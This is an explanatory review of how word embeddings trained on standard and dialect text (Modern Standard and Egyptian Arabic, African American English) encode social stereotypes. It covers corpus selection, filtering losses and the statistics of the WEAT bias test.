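# Social stereotypes in word embeddings trained on standard and colloquial language

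## Word embeddings, stereotypes and language varieties

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A computer program computes the numbers from a body of text, or corpus, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Engineers and social scientists use these lists to approximate the meanings of words. The lists also reflect social stereotypes. For example, in vectors built from news articles, *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*.

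The best-known findings on stereotypes in word embeddings come from news, books and general web pages. But hundreds of millions of people speak, and increasingly write, forms of language that differ from the standard written one. Only one small study, on Arabic, directly tests whether embeddings trained on dialect or on unedited public writing such as tweets contain different stereotypes. Most conclusions therefore depend on indirect evidence and on knowledge of how embeddings are trained.

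### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Word embeddings are based on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. Almeida and Xexéo (2019), in *Word Embeddings*, trace it to Zellig Harris in 1954.

To turn this into numbers, a program slides a window along the text, taking in a few words on either side of each word. In "the nurse checked the patient's chart", the window around *nurse* contains *checked* and *patient's*. Somewhere else in the corpus *doctor* has the same neighbours. Every word starts with random numbers. For each real pair of word and neighbour, training shifts the numbers so that the dot product of the two vectors goes up (multiply the lists position by position and add the results). For a few words drawn at random from the vocabulary, training pushes the dot product down. Bojanowski, Grave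 and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, write the quantity to minimise for one pair as

log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σ log(1 + e^(s(w, n)))

where s(w, c) is the dot product of the word w with its true neighbour c, and n runs over the random words, five of them in their experiments. The sum is small when true neighbours score high and random words score low. *Nurse* and *doctor* never need to appear in the same sentence. Training draws both towards *patient*, *ward* and *hospital*, and so they end up near each other.

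The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Dividing by the lengths ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ makes the cosine depend only on the vectors' directions. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Word embeddings typically have a few hundred numbers per word instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

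Most work on stereotypes uses one of three programs. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, from Google. Its skip-gram version predicts the surrounding words from the middle one, and its CBOW (continuous bag of words) version predicts the middle word from the average of those around it. GloVe first counts how often every word occurs near every other word in the whole corpus, then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence probabilities. The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes GloVe, gives the example of *ice* and *steam*. *Solid* occurs more often near *ice*, *gas* more often near *steam*, and *water* often near both, so the ratios of these probabilities show where *ice* and *steam* differ.

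FastText extends skip-gram by representing each word as the sum of vectors for its letter sequences. For *where*, these include *whe*, *her*, *ere* and longer sequences of up to six letters. Even a spelling that never occurred in the corpus therefore gets a usable vector. On a standard test of agreement with human similarity judgements, Bojanowski and colleagues found that the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.55 for Arabic but fell from 0.72 to 0.71 for English.

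All three programs produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence. Contextual models, including large language models, compute a new representation of a word each time it appears.

### How a stereotype gets into a vector

An embedding can link *nurse* with women even if no text says "nurses are women", because *nurse* and *she* appear in similar contexts across thousands of sentences. Simply counting word pairs would give the wrong result. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual and omit what is expected. By pair counts, *nurse* would be more male than *quarterback*. The vectors still place *nurse* on the female side because they draw on all of a word's contexts, not only those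 that include *male* or *female*.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) is one of the two starting points of this research. Bolukbasi et al. searched pretrained word2vec vectors from Google News for word pairs that differ as *she* and *he* do. In the notorious example from the title, subtracting the vector for *woman* from that for *man* gives nearly the same result as subtracting *homemaker* from *computer programmer*. Ten American crowd workers judged each of 150 such analogies. At least five of the ten called 29 of the analogies stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

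Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that one might have hoped for less gender stereotyping in word vectors trained on news, since the text was written largely by professional journalists. They also compared the news vectors with GloVe vectors trained on a general crawl of the web, and the two sets ordered occupations from female to male in much the same way (a rank correlation of 0.81). Changing both the corpus and the algorithm left the gender ranking of jobs mostly intact, so a dialect corpus would have to differ from the news in more than its source to overturn that ranking.

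The other starting point was *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. That test measures how quickly people pair one concept with another. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how close the vectors for two sets of target words lie to those for two sets of attribute words, and gives an effect size between about −2 and 2. Caliskan et al. found every human bias they tested for in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were (1.50), and European American names more than African American names (1.41). Male names were associated more with career and female names more with family (1.81), and mathematics was associated more with male words than the arts were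 (1.06).

In their discussion, Caliskan and colleagues propose applying the method to large bodies of writing by different demographic groups and comparing the biases. The comparison of standard and dialect embeddings grows out of that proposal. It requires large corpora written by the right people, and the original study suggests how difficult this may be, since some of the African American names from the original psychological test were too rare to use even in 840 billion words.

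Such a score may reflect prejudice, facts about the labour market, or both. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States, which suggests that the vectors record these facts as much as prejudice. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, regressed the bias of the Google News vectors on both the share of women in each job and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the job is. The ratings still predicted the bias, but the share of women no longer added anything significant. In that corpus, then, the vectors match the crowd workers' beliefs more closely than they match employment statistics, though those workers may not represent the American public. Differences between two corpora could still reflect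 either influence, because their writers may hold different beliefs or may simply write about different people doing different jobs.

### Where static embeddings remain in use

Contextual models have replaced static vectors in most language technology, but the stereotypes in static vectors still matter, partly because social scientists use these vectors as measuring instruments. Garg and colleagues compared vectors from each decade of the twentieth century to follow stereotypes of women and ethnic minorities over time. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes similar work on the meanings of class and of being overweight, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses historical Japanese vectors to study gender. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat embeddings of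 all kinds as a general way of measuring culture, from one person's concepts to whole ideologies. Stereotypes are the findings in this work, so the choice of training text matters, and a study of "Egyptian attitudes" that uses newspaper Arabic measures the attitudes expressed in newspapers.

Static word vectors are still used in small, fast classifiers, some of which help select the text that new language models are trained on. FastText can average the vectors of a text's words and use the result to assign a label. According to *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026), several leading systems for recognising which language a text is in are still built on it. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) notes that two such systems help to assemble FineWeb and HPLT, large text collections for training language models. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement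 Pipeline)* (2025) uses a fastText classifier to keep only the web pages it rates as informative.

*A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) cites usefulness for languages with little text, low computing requirements and ease of interpretation as reasons for releasing new GloVe vectors. Many dialects also have little text. *StaRSE* (2026), which builds a compact static model for Russian sentences, likewise points to settings where memory or hardware is limited.

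Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages?*, worked with 6.6 million words of Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, covering about 25 varieties. They had their models rank sentences by similarity and compared the rankings with those of native speakers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. FastText's skip-gram version scored 0.459, against 0.242 for ready-made fastText vectors from the Nahuatl Wikipedia. They tested only static models, and their case against a contextual one rests on estimates that it would need 10 to 100 million words. Scarce data does not always favour static models, though. In *Tangut Word Segmentation under Extreme Resource Scarcity* (2026), a study of an extinct language of medieval China, contextual training clearly improved the splitting of text into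 words, while static character vectors did no better than random ones.

### Standard and colloquial varieties

A variety is any form of a language used by a particular group or in a particular setting. The standard variety is the codified form used in schools, news and official writing. A colloquial variety, or dialect, is a form used in everyday communication.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) describes Arabic as the classic case of diglossia, a stable arrangement in which a high variety serves formal purposes and low varieties serve daily speech. Across the Arab world, Modern Standard Arabic is the high variety and regional dialects such as Egyptian are the low ones. Arabs read and understand the standard, but *ALDi* (2023) observes that most of them don't find it natural to speak spontaneously. *Digital diglossia* (2026) adds that the dialects have no standard form and no place in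 formal teaching.

Arabic dialects have no agreed spelling. *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (2024) lists several ways of writing the Beirut word for "small", some following the pronunciation and others the related standard word. Word2vec and GloVe treat each spelling as a separate word, so they learn each spelling's vector from only some of the word's occurrences.

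The old rule that Arabic speakers write the standard language and speak dialect has also weakened. *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020) describes a domain of written communication where the two now appear about equally. The boundary between them was never clear. *NADI 2024* (2024) cites the linguist Badawi, who distinguished five levels of spoken Arabic in Egypt alone, from classical to "illiterate colloquial", with the same speaker moving between levels depending on the occasion.

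African American English is much closer to its standard, with which it shares most of its vocabulary, but it has its own grammar. In "I be tripping", a Twitter example from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), *be* marks something habitual. Spelling can also reflect pronunciation, as in *talmbout* for "talking about". Millions of people across the United States speak this variety, but not all African Americans do, and not all of its speakers are African American. A corpus of the dialect therefore only approximately records what a demographic group writes, which matters for anyone following up the proposal of Caliskan and colleagues.

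Researchers usually look for dialect in user-generated text, meaning unedited public writing such as tweets, comments and forum posts, because dialects were mainly spoken until social media produced a large written record of them. But user-generated text is not always in dialect. *NADI 2024* reports that when annotators rated readers' comments on Arabic newspaper articles, their labels ranged from "no dialect" to "mostly dialect". Informality is not a reliable sign of dialect either, since *ALDi* notes that Arabic speakers can use the standard language informally and a dialect formally.

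Blodgett and colleagues sorted English words by whether they were typical of tweets aligned with African American or with white neighbourhoods, then looked them up in a list of 627,685 dictionary words. The list lacked 79.1% of the typically African American words and 58.2% of the typically white ones, a rough indication that most of the distance from the dictionary comes with Twitter itself. The remaining gap of 21 points is not all dialect, because it includes typing habits such as *dwn* for "down" that match no known feature of the spoken variety. Slang also contributes to the difference between sources. *Brainrot* and *periodt* have vectors in the set that Carlson and colleagues trained on web pages and Reddit, but not in the set from Wikipedia and newswire. If tweets and newspapers yield different stereotypes, dialect is therefore one of several possible explanations.

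### Three questions about dialect and bias

The phrase "dialect bias" covers at least three questions, and evidence on one often passes for evidence on another.

This research concerns what a model learns *from* dialect text. A researcher trains one set of word vectors on Modern Standard Arabic and another on Egyptian Arabic, then uses tests that are as similar as possible to check whether *mathematics* lies closer to the male words in one set than in the other.

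Much of the recent literature is instead about what models associate *with* people who speak a dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models matched the African American English writers with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder trial. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends the method to pairs of tweets with the same intent, which the models rate either separately or next to each other. These experiments use dialect only to test models that are already trained, so the results don't show whether African American English text contains more or fewer gender stereotypes than news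 text.

Blodgett and colleagues found that language identification tools and parsers were less accurate on African American English tweets than on tweets aligned with white speakers. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024), a survey, gives such drops in performance as its motivation.

Stereotypes in word vectors, prejudice against a variety's speakers and poor accuracy on their language can occur separately. Vectors from Egyptian tweets might contain milder gender stereotypes than vectors from newspapers, even if a language model still rates the people who wrote the tweets unfavourably and a parser still misanalyses their sentences. However, low accuracy can make stereotypes harder to measure. Vectors learned from too little text, with too many spellings, have weak associations of every kind, so a weak link between *mathematics* and *man* can be mistaken for an absence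 of prejudice.

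## Choosing the texts: what standard and dialect corpora contain

Differences between standard and dialect vectors reflect differences between the texts they were trained on. Standard text mostly comes from newspapers and encyclopedias, and dialect text from tweets, forums, song lyrics and transcribed speech, so the two usually differ in much more than grammar and vocabulary.

### Writers, subjects, readers and editors

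Suppose that the newspapers in one corpus mention mathematics mainly when they report on prizewinners, who are mostly men, while the tweets in another corpus come from teenagers complaining about their mathematics homework and their female teacher. *Mathematics* will then lie closer to *he* in the newspaper vectors than in the tweet vectors, even if the journalists and the teenagers have the same views about women's ability. This difference comes from the subject matter and would remain even if the teenagers tweeted in the standard language.

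What people write about depends on who they are. In *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers*, Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews (2022) argue that even a purely factual Wikipedia article reflects its author's values, because the author chose that topic over others and chose which facts to include. The group making these choices can be small. In July 2022, the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia had 190 active users, compared with 4,820 for the Modern Standard Arabic edition and 114,504 for the English one. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* attributes differences in content between language editions to local context, the community and its governance, and technology.

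The intended readers and the editing also affect what a text contains. A newspaper article is written for strangers, and an editor may cut a crude joke about wives, while a tweet to forty friends is posted as typed. But editing doesn't necessarily weaken a stereotype, as the Google News vectors show, perhaps because an editor who removes an insult doesn't change the fact that the nurse in the story is a woman.

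To separate the effect of dialect from these other differences, a researcher would ideally train vectors on four corpora: formal and informal text in both the standard variety and the dialect. If the informal standard and informal dialect texts gave the same scores, informality would explain them. Formal dialect text is hard to find because few people write much of it. Wikipedia is therefore attractive for Arabic, since it has separate editions in Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian and Moroccan that in principle differ only in variety.

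### Finding dialect text

The most common source of ready-made vectors for smaller languages relies on automatic language identification. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained fastText vectors on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Since one page can mix languages, they identified the language of each line separately. Their identifier uses sequences of two to four letters to choose among 176 languages. They trained it on 400 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia and on sentences from the website Tatoeba. From the crawl, they kept only lines of more than 100 characters for which the identifier's confidence was at least 0.8. Removing duplicate lines then cut the crawl by 37% and the Wikipedia text by 21%.

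These settings probably remove more dialect than standard text. An identifier trained on a dialect largely through encyclopedia text will give its highest confidence scores to web lines that resemble an encyclopedia. A line that mixes Egyptian with Modern Standard Arabic can split the confidence between the two and score below 0.8 for both. The 100-character minimum, some fifteen to twenty words, excludes most conversation. The tweets that Blodgett and colleagues sampled average 9.4 words. Grave and colleagues report the identifier's accuracy on three general test sets, but not for telling Egyptian from Modern Standard Arabic.

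Taking all the texts from one platform is simpler. AraVec, a set of Arabic vectors from 2017, includes vectors trained on tweets. *AraWEAT* (2020), which compares stereotypes in Modern Standard and Egyptian Arabic, cites AraVec as an available resource. But Arabic tweets come from Riyadh and Casablanca as well as Cairo, and some are in the standard language, so vectors trained on them represent user-generated Arabic in general.

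Blodgett and colleagues used location to match tweets with census data on racial composition. Of 16 billion tweets from 2013, 90 million had coordinates that matched a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. To keep casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and all tweets by people with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people.

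A neighbourhood is only a rough guide to how someone writes, so they combined it with the wording. Their statistical model treats each word of a tweet as drawn from one of four vocabularies, which correspond to four census categories (African American, white, Hispanic and Asian). It goes through the corpus hundreds of times and reassigns each word w to a vocabulary k with a probability proportional to

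(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α π_k) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of vocabulary k. N_wk is the number of times w currently belongs to k, N_k is the total number of words in k, V is the number of different words, and β is a small correction that prevents rare words from having a probability of zero. The second fraction accounts for the rest of the tweet and the author's location. N_m is the number of other words in the tweet, N_mk is how many of them currently belong to k, and π_k is the group's share of the population where the author tweets. The constant α, which they set to 10, determines how much weight the location gets.

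The tweet's location determines the initial estimate, but its wording can outweigh that. For example, suppose a ten-word tweet comes from an area that is 60% African American. If none of the other nine words belongs to the African American vocabulary, the second fraction is (0 + 6) / (9 + 10), or 0.32. If all nine do, it is (9 + 6) / (9 + 10), or 0.79.

Finally, they kept every tweet by users who drew at least 80% of their words from the African American vocabulary and less than 5% from the Hispanic and Asian ones combined. This gave 830,000 tweets, and the same procedure for white users gave 7.3 million.

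These two sets are unusually well matched for a study of stereotypes because they share a platform, a year and a set of filters. But selecting users by vocabulary favours people who write in the dialect most of the time and leaves out many who switch in and out of it. Users who share their location are also not typical of Twitter users as a whole. The African American set contains only about seven million words, because its tweets average seven to nine words each.

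The method also transfers badly to other kinds of text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to C4, a large filtered web crawl, and had three native speakers of African American English judge 1,054 of the texts it selected. The model's most confident choices were its least accurate. The judges found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne.

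### How filters remove dialect

Language identification can unintentionally remove dialect from a corpus. A developer who wants English text runs an identifier and discards everything it labels as another language. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a popular open-source identifier, labelled 13.2% of the African American tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white ones. They checked 300 rejected tweets from several identifiers by hand, and only three were clearly not in English.

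Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested whether the length of the tweets explained the gap, since short messages are harder to identify. They sorted 20,000 tweets into four length groups, each with 2,500 tweets from either side, and ran four identifiers on them. Here are the percentages that each identifier recognised as English in the shortest and longest groups:

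| Identifier | African American, up to 5 words | White, up to 5 words | African American, over 15 words | White, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter's own | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

Tweet length matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the shortest tweets, the difference ranges from 2.8 points for langid.py to 19.7 for Twitter's identifier. Among the longest, it is small, and for Twitter's identifier it is reversed. But 41.7% of the African American messages in the corpus have five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculate that an analyst who relied on Twitter's labels for messages this short would undercount African American opinions by 27% relative to white ones (1 − 54.0/73.7).

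Which tweets a language filter removes matters as much for word vectors as how many it removes. Language identifiers work from letter sequences, so they are most likely to misclassify tweets with unusual spellings. For example, langid.py classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with over 99.9% confidence. The dialect text left after filtering is therefore closer to the standard than what people actually wrote, and vectors trained on it will tend to understate any difference between dialect and standard. These identifiers date from 2017 or earlier, and the problem can be fixed. When Blodgett and colleagues added their own model as a second check, the share of strongly African American tweets recognised as English rose from 80.1% to 99.5%.

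Later filters cause further losses. Deas and colleagues searched 12 large English training corpora and found African American English in as little as 0.007% of documents. The figure was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection of educational pages that they used as a baseline. These percentages are rough because they used the model that had so many false hits on web pages. C4 allows a direct comparison because it exists with and without a block list of banned words. The list removes about 8% of all documents and 37% of those that the model labels African American English. It also changes the mix of grammatical features. Leaving out *is* or *are*, as in "he running", is the most common feature before the filter and much rarer after it. Most of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters that Deas and colleagues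 tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English.

Deas and colleagues found that the African American texts remaining in C4 include hip-hop lyrics and posts from companies' social media accounts that imitate the variety. The judges considered more than a quarter of the texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, although they agreed little on this. Vectors trained on these texts would reflect how women appear in song lyrics and advertising, which may differ greatly from how speakers of the variety talk about them at home.

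### The Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia

Two accounts had created most of the articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, which appears to avoid all these problems because it is a large body of formal text that the site labels as Egyptian. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,621,745 articles, almost 400,000 more than in the Modern Standard Arabic edition. One account had created 88.57% of them, and the other 6.99%.

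Maher Asaad Baker, one of the edition's most active contributors, described the method in a book, which Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews summarise. Baker queried Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, for all the items of one type, such as footballers. A program inserted the results into an English template with blanks for name, birth date, gender, citizenship and birthplace, and sent the text to Google Translate, which returned Modern Standard Arabic. Baker doesn't explain how this became Egyptian Arabic. Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews guess that common standard words were replaced with Egyptian ones from a word list, and suspect that many articles are still in Modern Standard Arabic.

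The resulting articles are short and repetitive. About 46% of them have fewer than 50 words. The 2024 study measured lexical diversity with a score that is roughly the average number of words one can read before the share of different words falls to 72%. The score is 45.69 for the Egyptian edition, 71.20 for the Modern Standard Arabic one and 89.77 for the small Moroccan one. One phrase about the celestial sphere occurs about 223,000 times. If no article repeats it, it appears in almost a third of the articles with 50 words or more.

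It isn't certain how much of the edition is template translation. Alshahrani and colleagues put it at 42.72% in one place and at 95.56% in another, where they count everything by the two accounts. Wikipedia's records don't help, because they list all the articles as the work of human users. To find articles that people wrote, the 2024 study kept those from before December 2019 with more than five edits, more than three editors and mostly human editing. Only 11,126 qualified. Classifiers using the number of edits or editors separated these from template articles with up to 100% accuracy, but that proves little, since the same numbers had defined the two groups. A classifier using only word vectors of the text reached 99.02%, which shows that the template articles do read differently.

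Unlike the Standard Arabic Wikipedia, the Egyptian Arabic edition is not mainly the work of people writing in Arabic, so measurements of stereotypes in it partly reflect its article templates. The footballer template, for example, puts a word for the player's gender next to "football player" in every article. If nine in ten of the footballers in Wikidata are men, the vectors will link football with men to about that degree, regardless of what Egyptians think about women who play.

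In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) trained models on each edition and tested them with 1,520 analogies about Arab countries, such as "Cairo is to Egypt as Rabat is to what?" Accuracy with word2vec's CBOW version was 53.88% for the Modern Standard Arabic edition and 13.88% for the Egyptian edition. They also trained contextual models to fill in a missing word. The right word was among the top ten predictions 43.12% of the time for Modern Standard Arabic and 8.12% for Egyptian.

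They blame the template translation, but their experiment can't establish that, because the Egyptian edition was also much smaller (66 million words, against 259 million for Modern Standard Arabic) and they didn't train a model on it with the template articles removed. They removed the bot-written articles from the Modern Standard Arabic edition, which took out 40% of its articles but only 3% of its words, and accuracy barely changed (53.22%). The study didn't measure stereotypes, though vectors with accuracy this low would probably understate them.

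### Which Egyptian vectors contain the template text

The mass creation of template articles came too late to affect the best-known vectors. In mid-2019 the Egyptian edition had only about 20,000 articles. Rapid growth began late that year, and in June 2020 alone the edition gained about 253,000 articles, more than ten times as many as the English Wikipedia gained that month. Grave and colleagues used a Wikipedia copy from 11 September 2017 and a web crawl from May 2017, and the ready-made vectors that *AraWEAT* cites also date from 2017. The template articles therefore can't explain differences found in those vectors, but they could easily distort a repeat of the study using vectors from a newer copy of Wikipedia.

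The older vectors have a different weakness because they were trained on little text, an encyclopedia of at most about 20,000 articles. That encyclopedia was also a main source of the Egyptian text used to train the identifier. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, tested ready-made fastText vectors for two West African languages, Yorùbá and Twi, and found them poor because there was too little training text or its quality was low. The remedy was to train new vectors on carefully selected text.

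For Egyptian Arabic, that remedy is now practical. Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Nile-Chat*, gathered text to train language models for Egyptian, and most of it comes from outside Wikipedia:

| Source | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 829 million | 854,000 audio and video recordings |
| FineWeb-2, Egyptian portion | 439 million | 1.4 million web documents |
| Egyptian Forums Corpus, small version | 201 million | Posts on sport, health, politics, religion, travel and technology |
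| Egyptian Wikipedia, September 2024 | about 80 million | Over 1.6 million pages |
| Egyptian Datasets Collection | about 62 million | Social media, comments, lyrics and forums |
| Habibi, Egyptian portion | about 1 million | Song lyrics |

These add up to about 1.6 billion words, but Shang and colleagues give the total as 1.15 billion, so they may have used only part of some sources. When they took Egyptian documents from Wikipedia for translation exercises, they removed the astronomy articles, which were overrepresented, and used an identifier to exclude pages that weren't in Egyptian.

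Of these sources, the forum corpus looks the most useful for studying stereotypes, because Egyptians wrote it for one another on a wide range of everyday subjects. The transcripts are larger and closer to speech, but the speakers may be addressing an audience. The FineWeb-2 portion is a web crawl, so it depends on automatic identification and may have the same gaps as older crawls. All these sources are mainly in Arabic script, while many Egyptians, especially younger ones, also write their dialect in Latin letters and numerals, as in *7aga gameda*. Shang and colleagues produced their Latin-script text by having the language model Claude convert Arabic-script text, so it doesn't add anything Egyptians themselves wrote in Latin letters.

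A suitable counterpart in Modern Standard Arabic is harder to find. Using newspapers would bring back the difference between journalism and conversation. Forum posts in the standard language, on the same subjects and from the same years, would remove much of that difference, but the people who choose to write in it may also be older, more educated or more religious than those who write in Egyptian.

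## Writing the word lists and scoring the stereotypes

After training one set of vectors on standard text and another on dialect, a researcher needs lists of words to test and a formula that turns those words' vectors into a score. Badly chosen words or a misread score can make two corpora seem to differ in their stereotypes when they don't, or hide a real difference.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

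The mathematics and arts test of Caliskan and colleagues uses eight target words from mathematics (*math*, *algebra*, *geometry*, *calculus*, *equations*, *computation*, *numbers* and *addition*) and eight from the arts, such as *poetry*, *dance* and *sculpture*. The attribute words are eight male words, such as *he*, *son* and *brother*, and eight female words, such as *she*, *daughter* and *sister*.

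Call the target lists X and Y and the attribute lists A and B. Each target word w first gets a score, its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the male words. The test statistic is the sum of the mathematics scores minus the sum of the arts scores:

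S = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The effect size uses means instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) − mean of s(y, A, B)) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

The further d is from zero, the stronger the bias. A positive value means that mathematics is more male than the arts, and a negative value means the opposite.

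A permutation test then checks whether the division into mathematics and arts matters. It pools the target words, splits them into equal halves in every possible way and computes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits for which S is at least as large as for the actual split into mathematics and arts.

Suppose that two mathematics words score 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words score −0.02 and −0.06. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.073, so the effect size is 0.12 / 0.073, or about 1.64. Some programs use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of words instead of one fewer. This gives a standard deviation of 0.063 and an effect size of 1.90. With 16 words, the two versions differ by only 3%. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic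 Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that the population version always lies between −2 and 2.

Despite the effect size of 1.64, p is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest value possible with two words a side. There are only six ways to split four words into two pairs, and the real split has the highest of the six values of S (0.24, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.24). Three words a side allow 20 splits and a minimum p of 0.05, and four a side allow 70 splits and a minimum of 0.014. The usual eight a side allow 12,870 splits. Caliskan and colleagues' p-value of 0.018 for mathematics and the arts means that about 230 of these had an S at least as high as that of the real split.

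With eight words on each side, the effect sizes of random splits have a standard deviation of 0.5, regardless of the scores. About one random split in twenty therefore falls outside the range from −1 to 1. An effect size of 0.5 is an ordinary result of chance in this test, although psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Caliskan and colleagues warn against interpreting their figures like those from human experiments, because the "subjects" are words, not people.

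The p-value is also one-sided, so it only tests for the expected stereotype. If mathematics were strongly associated with female words in a dialect corpus, p would be close to 1. A researcher who doesn't know the direction of the association in advance should use a two-sided test, which also counts splits that are equally extreme in the other direction.

### What changes the effect size

If all four scores in the example are halved, the difference of means falls to 0.06 and the standard deviation to 0.037, but the effect size is still 1.64. Weakening all the associations by the same factor therefore doesn't lower it. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) illustrates WEAT with invented scores of 0.5 and 0.3 for two male words and −0.3 and −0.6 for two female words. The difference between the male and female means is seven times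 as large as in the example above, but the effect size, about 1.9 by the population formula, is practically the same.

Noise lowers the effect size because it moves some words' scores up and others down. If it changes the mathematics scores to 0.14 and 0.02 and the arts scores to 0.02 and −0.10, the means still differ by 0.12, but the standard deviation rises to 0.098 and the effect size falls to 1.22. Noise from a small dialect corpus can therefore make stereotypes look milder than they are.

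Caliskan and colleagues probably had this problem when they repeated their tests on the Google News vectors, whose corpus is about an eighth the size of their web corpus. The effect size for mathematics and the arts barely changed, from 1.06 to 0.97. But it fell from 1.41 to 0.58 for European American and African American names, and from 1.21 to −0.08 for the names of young and old people. They note that names are rare in the news corpus, which makes the statistics for names noisier. The two sets of vectors also come from different algorithms and different kinds of text, so noise may not explain the whole drop.

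The effect size can move in the opposite direction from the bias, because it depends on how much the scores vary within each group as well as on the gap between the groups. Schröder and colleagues tested stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small contextual model. The scores of the male and female jobs were more clearly separated with a shorter list of jobs than with a longer one, but the effect size was lower.

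WEAT also ignores any bias that both target lists share. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the effect size unchanged, so a corpus that associates every subject with men can produce the same effect size as one that associates only mathematics with men. For this reason, Schröder and colleagues stress that the test can confirm a stereotype but can't show that there is none.

Reporting the raw scores s(w, A, B) alongside the effect size helps, but their scale also depends on the embedding. Schröder and colleagues show that the highest possible score equals the distance between the average male vector and the average female vector, with each word's vector scaled to length 1 before averaging. If *he* and *she* have nearly the same vector in the dialect embedding, no word there can score far from zero. A careful comparison therefore reports the mean score of each target list, the highest possible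 score and the effect size for both corpora.

### Three other tests

*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) introduced the Embedding Coherence Test. The test averages the vectors of a set of male words and, separately, those of the matching female words. It then ranks a list of occupations by closeness to each average and computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If the rankings are identical, the correlation is 1 and the test detects no bias. Lower values mean more bias, down to −1 for opposite rankings.

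In vectors trained on the English Wikipedia, Dev and Phillips found a correlation of 0.80. After they removed the main gender direction from every vector, the correlation rose to 0.996, which suggests that almost no bias was left. But the WEAT effect size for career and family words only fell from 1.62 to 1.23, so the two tests lead to very different conclusions.

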